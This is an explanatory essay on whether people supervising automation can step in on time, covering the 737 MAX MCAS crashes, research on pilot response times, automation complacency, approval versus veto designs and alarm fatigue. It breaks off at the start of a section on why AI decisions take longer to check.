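The stabiliser would reach its mechanical stop before the largest of these values. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. Two ten-second activations with a five-second pause between them take 25 seconds, so a pilot who barely used the trim switches had less than half a minute before this happened. A pilot who fully corrected every activation could in principle keep flying for as long as the fuel lasted.

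Pressing the thumb switches briefly therefore stopped the movement only temporarily, because MCAS could start again five seconds later and add as much as another 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilots undo each activation almost completely. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer had written that a pilot who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but added that he didn't think it was a safety issue.

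Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### Where the assumed response time came from

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control movement, counter it with normal use of the controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that they would follow memorised procedures. The FAA supported this in its flight-test guide, telling manufacturers to assume "immediate action" by the pilot to remove such forces.

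The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces a four-second allowance to the FAA's guidance on approving autopilots and similar systems. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds. The figures are compatible if the four seconds consist of one to recognise the problem and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found no studies that supported the guidance on recognition and reaction times.

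Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it rated an unneeded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the level for failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Designers usually have to keep a major failure below one in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The lower rating also meant that Boeing didn't have to give MCAS a second sensor, which would have made the pilots' speed matter less.

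Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as November 2012, when an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser in a steep, tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cut-out switches and found the result "catastrophic" because the crew couldn't stop the aircraft from gaining speed. The engineer asked whether Boeing should use the catastrophic rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough.

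Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and June 2018, but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The 2019 congressional hearings used the last of these documents, but Boeing had known of the result for more than five years by then. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known about the slow response, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

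A test with two pilots in one manoeuvre can't show how many airline crews would be too slow. But it should have prompted a larger test, because the slow pilot worked for Boeing and was taking part in a test of this failure. If the median response time were four seconds and responses varied as much as in the earlier invented alarm example, about 13% would take more than ten seconds. That spread was typical of the Oak Ridge reactor crews, though nobody has shown that it applies to pilots.

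### Lion Air, October 2018

One Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on two consecutive flights. The table compares those flights with the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | About 59° too high |
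| False alerts from take-off onwards | Stall warning, speed and altitude disagreements | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
| Automatic nose-down movements | Several | 2, then more than 20 in six minutes | 3 |
| Correction with the thumb switches | Crew countered them | Crew countered all but the last few | Captain undid part of the first and all of the second |
| Cut-out switches | Used, reversed, then used again | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
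| Result | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

On the first flight, the stall warning, which shakes the control column, began as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off and continued until the flight ended. MCAS first acted once the flaps were up. The crew countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

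This crew was not especially fast. Even three full activations take 40 seconds including the pauses between them, ten times the assumed response time. The pilots had time to work out what was wrong because they kept undoing the movement, which kept the aircraft controllable. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit may also have helped. Turning the motor back on was risky, but it confirmed that they had found the cause.

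After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not about the trim problem or the use of the cut-out switches. The next crew therefore didn't know that the previous crew had found a remedy.

On flight 610 the next morning, the false readings and the stall warning came back. The table gives the order of events.

| Stage of the flight | What happened |
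|---|---|
| Take-off | The captain's column starts shaking, and the two pilots' instruments disagree about speed and altitude |
| Climb | The first officer asks a controller for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed |
| Flaps fully up | MCAS trims the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trim it back up |
| Five seconds after that correction | MCAS acts again, and the crew correct it again |
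| Next two minutes, roughly | The crew extend the flaps, and MCAS stops |
| Last six minutes | The crew retract the flaps, and MCAS acts more than 20 times |
| Last few activations | The crew no longer undo the whole movement, and the aircraft dives into the sea |

Extending the flaps stopped MCAS from acting, but the crew had no way of knowing this. In the last six minutes, MCAS acted at least once every 18 seconds on average. The captain kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose up, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Until the handover, using the cut-out switches would probably have been enough, because the captain had kept the stabiliser close to its correct position. After a few incomplete corrections, the crew would also have had to bring the nose back up before the aircraft hit the water.

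The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, identifies reliance on a single sensor as a design weakness. One bad reading had caused the stall warning, the incorrect speed and altitude indications, and then the MCAS activations.

### The months between the crashes

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the signs of a false sensor reading but did not mention MCAS by name. It told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, then leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. It also noted that pilots could use the thumb switches to relieve the force on the column before switching the motor off.

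The FAA also estimated the risk of letting the aircraft fly until Boeing had changed the software. It found that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly within ten seconds, according to chairman Peter DeFazio's opening statement in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing.

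The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 99% of responses would come within ten seconds. If every slow response led to a crash, 15 crashes at a failure rate of 1% would mean about 1,500 false activations. At the illustrative rate of 13%, the same activations would cause almost 200 crashes. If the median response time were four seconds and only 1% of responses took more than ten, response times would have to vary less than they did for any of the ten faults in the Oak Ridge simulator. That would be surprising with several alarms sounding at once.

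### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The crew of flight 302 recognised the problem and used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was far out of trim. The times and trim positions below come from the flight data in Ethiopia's preliminary report. One trim unit is about one degree of stabiliser movement, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened | Trim position |
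|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | MCAS trims the nose down | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 | The captain briefly trims the nose up | 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS acts again | Down to 0.4 |
| 28 | The captain trims up for longer | Up to 2.3 |
| 35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the crew use them soon afterwards | 2.3 |
| 191 | Two short electric trim inputs show that the motor is connected again | 2.1 to 2.3 |
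| 200 | MCAS acts for about five seconds | Down to 1.0 |
| 223 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

The pilots used the cut-out switches about half a minute after MCAS first activated. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, with the stabiliser still 2.3 units below its starting position. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level while they tried to trim by hand. The engines remained at take-off thrust and the aircraft sped up, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. Aerodynamic forces at 350 knots are about twice those at 250 knots.

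At the rate of the captain's last correction, about ten more seconds on the thumb switches would have returned the stabiliser to its starting position. The crew would then have had five seconds to switch off the motor before MCAS could act again. This was the best sequence available, but the crew had to understand that they should finish trimming before using the emergency switch.

The crew probably reconnected the motor because they needed the electric trim, as the wheel was too hard to turn by hand. This also reconnected MCAS, and their two short trim inputs led to its last activation. A separate switch that disabled MCAS but left the electric trim working would have made this choice unnecessary.

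### Too many alarms at once

For its safety assessment, Boeing tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the wheel turn and the nose drop, but they had no stall warning, false speed readings or conflicting altitude readings to deal with, so the test left out most of the diagnosis.

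In a standard runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS moved it intermittently. The stall warning suggested the aircraft was too slow. Pilots normally respond to a stall by lowering the nose, but MCAS was already pushing it too low. The speed and altitude alerts had their own checklists. The Lion Air crew that landed safely completed three checklists, only one of which included the cut-out switches.

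The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One faulty sensor can set off many alerts because each connected system issues an alert for its own symptom, and none of these alerts shows the pilots what to do first. FAA rules already required alerts to be understandable when several appear together, so the weakness was in how Boeing and the FAA had checked compliance.

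In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA.

1. Make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified transport aircraft.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
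4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the existing assumptions.
6. Develop design standards for tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such tools on transport aircraft.

The fourth and fifth recommendations address the assumed response time most directly. They are more useful than a new number of seconds would be, because the time pilots need depends on the failure and on what else is happening in the cockpit.

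### Was flight 302 recoverable?

Ethiopia's investigators and the NTSB disagreed about the cause of the second crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian final report. The report gives the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, and calls MCAS's activation "unrecoverable".

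The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's handling of the event. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures then in place, FlightGlobal reported. It also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators considered the sensor defective. The NTSB published these comments itself in December 2022 because the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022), and it later objected to several other findings (NTSB, 2023).

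The NTSB is probably right that the crew could have recovered in the first minute. The earlier Lion Air crew had done so with less information, and the captain of flight 302 had the stabiliser moving back towards trim just before the crew used the cut-out switches. Reducing thrust would also have helped. "Unrecoverable" is a much better description of the last activation, because the aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds after that activation began.

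But the test of time available against time required shows that a physically possible recovery is not enough to justify relying on pilots. The design needed almost every crew to recover, and only one of the three did. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but the third crew had been warned by the FAA's order and still couldn't save the aircraft. The NTSB's comments on crew handling are also compatible with its 2019 finding that Boeing had misjudged how crews would respond.

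### The redesign

After the changes Boeing described in October 2019, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome MCAS's largest movement with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, with new procedures and simulator training.

On all three flights, the sensor readings differed by at least 20 degrees, so comparing them would have prevented MCAS from acting. With only two sensors, the computers can't tell which is wrong, so they switch MCAS off, which is acceptable because the aircraft needs it only in unusual conditions. Two sensors could still agree on a false value, as they did on the Lufthansa A321, and the other two changes cover that case.

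Limiting MCAS to one activation prevents the movement from building up, and the column override makes the pilot's natural response effective. Together, these changes largely remove the deadline. A pilot who takes 30 seconds to diagnose a false activation now has to hold a heavier column for that time, which is tiring but should be manageable. This is better than training every crew to respond in four seconds, because it also protects crews that take longer.

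The redesign did less to address false alarms, since one bad sensor could still make the control column shake throughout a flight. In December 2022 Congress required further changes to the MAX, including another way to check the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

### What has changed in the assumptions since

In 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to begin an expert review of the pilot response times that it and manufacturers assume, including for failures that set off several conflicting alerts. The review had to compare these assumptions with operational data and human-factors research, and consider differences in pilot training around the world.

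Progress on methods was slower. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, found that there was still no guidance on validating the crew behaviour assumed in a hazard assessment. It recommended that manufacturers record each assumption and test it with representative pilots, including in combination with other cockpit systems. Testing this way would have exposed the gap in Boeing's simulator tests.

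The FAA published draft guidance on system safety assessments in December 2022, intended to match European guidance more closely, and adopted a final version in 2024. Work on alerting has taken longer. Five years after the NTSB asked for design standards, the FAA's human-factors advisers saw an "urgent need" for experiments on how alerts should direct a crew's attention (FAA, 2024). They asked for the research to begin as soon as possible and expected it to take several years.

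Manufacturers have also written some of the methods. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) sets out how to choose pilots for certification tests. This guidance is voluntary unless regulators adopt it, but it addresses a weakness in the original work on MCAS, which relied on Boeing's own pilots. They know the aircraft far better than most airline crews do, and one of them still took more than ten seconds to respond.

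## Do people who watch reliable automation step in on time?

People who supervise reliable automation often don't step in on time. In experiments, they tend to miss errors that they would catch if they did the job themselves, and to take longer to act when the automation fails. Requiring their approval before each action doesn't reliably solve the problem, because people also approve wrong actions. These difficulties appear even with systems that people know well and have watched for hours, unlike MCAS, which most 737 MAX pilots didn't know existed.

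### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why taking over from automation is hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over is harder than the routine work, and operators no longer do the routine work that taught them how the process behaves.

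Without practice, operators lose their feel for how far to move a control and when. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an unskilled one overshoots and corrects back and forth. After years of only watching, a skilled operator may start to overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether swinging readings come from a fault or from their own handling.

Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has paid little attention and gets two minutes' notice, as with the reactor valves, has to decide from a few readings.

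If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear which of its decisions the operator should reject.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industrial experience. Later evidence supports her claims about thinking skills more strongly than her claims about manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed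 instruments. A supervisor may therefore be able to work the controls before understanding what has gone wrong.

### Watching compared with doing

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how well people monitor automation while they are busy with other tasks. People without flying experience steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Participants had to spot any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability rose and fell during the session.

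When people had only the engine gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed. A test in which someone does nothing but watch will therefore overstate how well supervisors with other duties catch faults. The result also suggests that steady performance encourages people to stop checking, which is a problem because engineers try to make automation perform steadily.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. Participants' control ranged from deciding everything themselves to leaving it all to the program. When the program failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what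 the facts meant. People who had kept some control were less affected.

The task was simple and nobody was in danger, so the delay in seconds can't be applied to a power plant. The delay still shows why a display that keeps the operator informed may not be enough. People seem to understand a situation better when they have to use the information to make a choice.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation clearly improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but it tended to worsen people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. Because the experiments used very different tasks and measures, the combined result shows the direction of these effects but not how long people typically take to step in.

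The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. Systems that require a person's approval and systems that allow a veto both choose the action and leave the person to judge it. Replacing a veto with an approval button may therefore do little to restore the person's understanding.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such models describe complex work, and they did not find the same trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Experts who know the whole plant may cope better than students who have just learned a laboratory task. But an experiment with a few professional crews can also miss a real effect, so their result justifies caution about the trade-off but does not refute it.

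Loss of awareness also limits how many machines one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) modeled the time drones spend waiting because their operator has lost track of them. Including this time cut the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36%, even when the drones acted unless someone objected.

### Does requiring approval catch more errors?

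There is only weak evidence that requiring a person's approval catches more errors than giving them a veto. Approval ought to catch more, because the machine can't act until the person does something.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each, the pilots received air traffic control instructions that led to a conflict, either because the instructions contained incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried out sound instructions inappropriately. The pilots had to agree before the automation went ahead. They often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when short of time.

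They most often missed conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is moving to a parallel runway. Pilots tend to check only that the computer has made the change they requested.

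Such an approval contributed to an accident in 1995, when a Boeing 757 hit a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia. Air traffic controllers had cleared the aircraft to a radio beacon called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away, and the aircraft turned almost back the way it had come while descending among mountains. According to Olson, the crew were hurrying to prepare for an unexpected approach and took almost a minute to realise that they were going the wrong way.

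The descent experiment showed that approval can fail, but it didn't test whether a veto would do better. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by approving the computer's proposals or by vetoing them. Approval had some clear performance advantages over manual control and veto. Its effect on workload depended on how many drones people supervised and how accurate the computer was. The computer was wrong at most 5% of the time, so participants had few errors to catch. A 2004 study by Ruff and colleagues found no difference between approval and veto.

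Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto with a stated time limit. Twelve people, many with military or flying experience, supervised four simulated drones each as the drones attacked ground targets. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to prevent the strike. Each person used one of four designs in two sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In every design except the veto, the operator had to arm and fire each weapon.

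| Design | What the computer did | Score in the busier session | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | Similar to the timeline and veto designs | More |
| Timeline | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Similar to the manual and veto designs | Fewer |
| Suggestions | Also predicted busy periods and suggested changes | Significantly lower | Fewer |
| Veto | Armed and fired by itself, with up to 30 seconds' notice | Similar to the manual and timeline designs | More |

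Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators with a veto became complacent. They best understood what was happening at the time, presumably because they had less to do, yet they allowed more wrong strikes than operators using the timeline or suggestions. But complacency about automatic firing can't explain why the operators who fired every weapon by hand also hit more wrong targets.

The differences in wrong strikes between designs were not statistically significant. The whole experiment had only eight wrong strikes, and each design had three users, so one careless person could have produced the pattern. Seven of the eight happened in the busier session. If every operator had the intended number of chances to make this mistake, the error rate was about 19% in the busier session and 4% in the quieter one. Workload seems to have mattered more than whether operators had to fire the weapon or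 could veto it.

The suggestions design comes closest to approval, and it did worst because of how people used it. Its display highlighted possible future busy periods, and operators repeatedly asked headquarters to delay strikes to avoid them, which added to their work at the worst time. In an older study that Bainbridge describes, a computer aid similarly made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answer.

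Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, measured how quickly six licensed pilots flying simulated drones responded to collision warnings from TCAS. The pilots took 10.8 seconds on average to enter a new altitude through the route map and 12.2 seconds with a control meant to be quicker. With a veto design, in which the computer prepared the change and the pilots only had to accept or reject it, they averaged 3.5 seconds. The computer made the change itself if they had not responded within five seconds, so this average could not exceed five seconds.

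Pilots would probably take about as long to click an approval button. The main difference would be in the roughly 4% of warnings they left unanswered, where the drone avoided the other aircraft anyway with a veto but would have kept its course with approval. The veto seems to have placed few extra demands on the pilots. They rated the time pressure at 4.4 out of 10 with the veto, 3.9 when the computer did everything and 6.0 when they entered changes through the map. With only six pilots, the veto rating did not differ significantly from the other two.

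Requiring approval therefore has a clear disadvantage when people are slow, and it may not catch more errors. Cummings and Mitchell still doubt that a veto is suitable for firing weapons. Their doubt seems right because a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one, but their experiment doesn't show that requiring approval would prevent more wrong strikes.

### Vigilance, automation bias and alarm fatigue

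People can step in late because they don't notice the problem, because they trust the machine's information about it, or because they no longer take its alarms seriously. Each delays a different part of the response.

People get worse at spotting rare signals as they keep watching, which delays detection. This decline is called vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The figure rose only slightly over the next hour, to 28%.

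Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody can watch a mostly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. That overstates Mackworth's own result, since people in his test still caught almost three-quarters of the signals after two hours. But his signals came every two and a half minutes on average, while an operator may wait years for a serious fault in a reliable plant. Making operators write down the readings is a weak safeguard because, as Bainbridge points out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

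A loud alarm solves most of the detection problem, but automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without checking other evidence, can then delay the diagnosis. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some students an automated aid for a simulated flying task. The aid was usually right, and the students could check it against accurate gauges. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

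Professionals also act on false automated warnings without checking them. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a message alone. Automation bias can make the first response very quick, because the person skips the check. The delay comes afterwards, while they work out that the machine was wrong, and by then it may be too late to stop its action.

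Alarm fatigue delays or prevents the decision to act. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. If only a quarter of alarms are true, people who respond at that rate and can't tell which alarms are true will miss about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

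Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Adding alarms helps people who have stopped looking at the display, but also gives them more false alarms to ignore. The operators at Braskereidfoss already had plenty of alarms on the night of the flood, and more of the same kind would not have helped.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during take-off. Each event came once as pilots know it from training and once unexpectedly.

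Nearly all the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the events took the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the events came as a surprise. The pilots had the necessary skills and had practised the response many times, but they had little practice at recognising when to use it.

A window based on training results will therefore be too short for more people than the designers expect. Surprise could have an even larger effect during an ordinary flight, because these pilots knew they were in a simulator. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS also made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight.

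Surprise can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which a computer automatically loaded air traffic control instructions into the autopilot. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's altitude and were less likely to notice that an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix the autopilot, even though it was doing what the instruction required. More time would have helped them only if they had used it to check their altitude.

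In other cases, operators begin to intervene in time, but their natural response is to use the wrong control. In 1994, the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots, still trying to land, pushed it down with the elevators. On that version of the aircraft, pushing against the autopilot did not disconnect it. The pilots didn't work out why the aircraft was resisting them, and it pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

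### When people veto correct actions

A supervisor can also do harm by stepping in when the machine is right, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Experiments on supervision usually count the errors people miss and much less often count the correct actions they block.

In the veto design of Kenny and Fern's drone study, every automatic manoeuvre followed the collision warning. The pilots responded to about 96% of warnings but complied with only 90%, so they went against roughly 6% to 10% of them, depending on how the unanswered warnings were counted. One reason for not complying was that pilots did not think a collision would happen. They may sometimes have been right, but without a window they could not confirm this by sight.

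When a machine is reliable, even a supervisor who rarely vetoes correct actions can block more correct actions than wrong ones. Suppose 10 of the machine's 1,000 proposed actions are wrong. A supervisor who stops 6 of those 10 but also blocks 6% of the 990 correct actions will block about 59 correct ones. The veto is then worth having only if a wrong action does at least about ten times as much harm as a missing one. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, the same supervisor would stop 60 of them and block 54 correct ones. As a machine improves, a larger share of vetoes will be mistakes unless people also become more selective.

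Judging when to step in is also difficult. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work with a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would deal only with exceptions. Controllers who step in early have little evidence of a conflict and may divert an aircraft that would have stayed clear, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time left to separate the aircraft. Giving controllers more time to intervene therefore helps only if the evidence also arrives earlier.

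Some people take control for reasons unrelated to safety. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She connects this with the value people place on their skills and the boredom of being responsible for a machine that rarely needs intervention. Running the process manually would have kept the operators in practice, but they lost the protection and steadier control that the automation provided.

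### Testing the remedies

Better displays should help operators, but the results have been mixed. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error on it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. A clearer layout would probably have helped them. But in the drone experiment, the computer highlighted likely and unlikely busy periods in the same way, and operators under pressure treated them as equally likely. Designers therefore have to test new displays on busy people, because a display that seems helpful when there is plenty of time to study it may not help under pressure.

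Displays should also show how much correction the automation is applying. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can correct no further. This happened on the China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. After an engine failed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected it, they were not prepared for the force they suddenly needed. A warning that the autopilot was nearing its limit would have given them time to prepare.

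Manual practice has more direct support. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in the laboratory in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Some participants took over the engine-monitoring task for ten minutes mid-session, and afterwards they caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. Operators could easily practise on a dam gate in calm weather, but not on a reactor's emergency valves, so operators of rarely used safety systems need a simulator.

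The type of simulator training also matters. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of ten pilots practise the same control problem. The group that trained on varied scenarios, without knowing what would come next, did better in a later surprise test than the group that trained on predictable ones. The sample was small, but the result fits the earlier tests by Casner and colleagues, and varying the scenarios costs little. Crews cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, however, so they also need general ways to keep the process stable while they diagnose the fault.

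Intermediate automation is a compromise between routine performance and readiness for failure. The combined experiments suggest leaving the choice of action to people if the main worry is that the automation will fail. This slows ordinary work and can't help when people have only a few seconds to act. The drone studies also show that details matter, since one found an advantage for approval, one found no difference, and in a third the design closest to approval did worst.

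The evidence for reducing false alarms is less clear in real workplaces than in the laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined alerts at five US control centres. Almost half the alerts were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves and may already have noticed the conflict, so they probably depend less on the alarm than the laboratory participants did.

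Making alarms more selective can also leave operators less time to step in. If a dam's alarm goes off at 5 centimetres above the normal level and the water rises 20 centimetres an hour, moving the alarm to 15 centimetres would prevent some false alarms from waves but shorten the override window by half an hour. A confirming sensor, like those used for turbine trips, avoids this delay.

Recent proposals mostly extend these older ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on people who supervise AI software, many of whom stop paying attention after approving a series of requests. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating supervisors. They argue for these measures but do not test them, so it is still uncertain how much each would help.

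Mackworth's results give some support to rotating supervisors, because most of the decline in his test came within the first hour. But if a new supervisor needs 15 to 30 minutes to become familiar with the process, one who is replaced every half-hour might never fully understand what is happening. Overlapping shifts would avoid this by letting the next person follow the process before taking over, but the owner would have to pay two people during the overlap.

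## What changes when an AI system makes the decision?

An operator may need longer to check a decision made by an AI system than one made by a fixed rule, but the physical process allows no extra time. In power plants, grids, dams and cockpits, AI mostly gives advice and people or conventional software act, so there is little direct evidence on how well operators can stop an AI system. The main rules and guidance call for people to be able to step in but don't set a minimum time for doing so.

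The difference comes mainly from learned models. Their behaviour results from training on data, not from rules written by engineers as in conventional control software.

### What AI does in these systems today

In 2026, suppliers offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US power reactors, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of these tools is a virtual assistant from Atomic Canyon. An assistant gives staff information and doesn't move valves, so accepting these tools doesn't mean that most US reactors are run by AI. NRC research projects also use AI for office work, such as planning inspections and analysing regulatory documents.

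Engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States according to *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026). The test is evidence of remote automation but not of AI making decisions, because an ordinary feedback controller can also adjust a reactor's power.

Grid operators use machine-learning models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and hydropower companies use them to forecast how much water will reach a reservoir. These forecasts affect which power stations run and when gates open, but people often have hours to notice a mistake. Much of a grid's fastest protection uses preset thresholds. For example, relays automatically disconnect some customers if the frequency falls too far.

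In airliners, the autopilot and envelope protection follow rules that engineers wrote and tested. Learned models have flown aircraft in experiments. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but did not have to during the dogfights, according to DARPA, the US military's research agency. This was human-on-the-loop control by test pilots who were watching for trouble, a very different situation from a long routine flight.

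### Why a learned model takes longer to check

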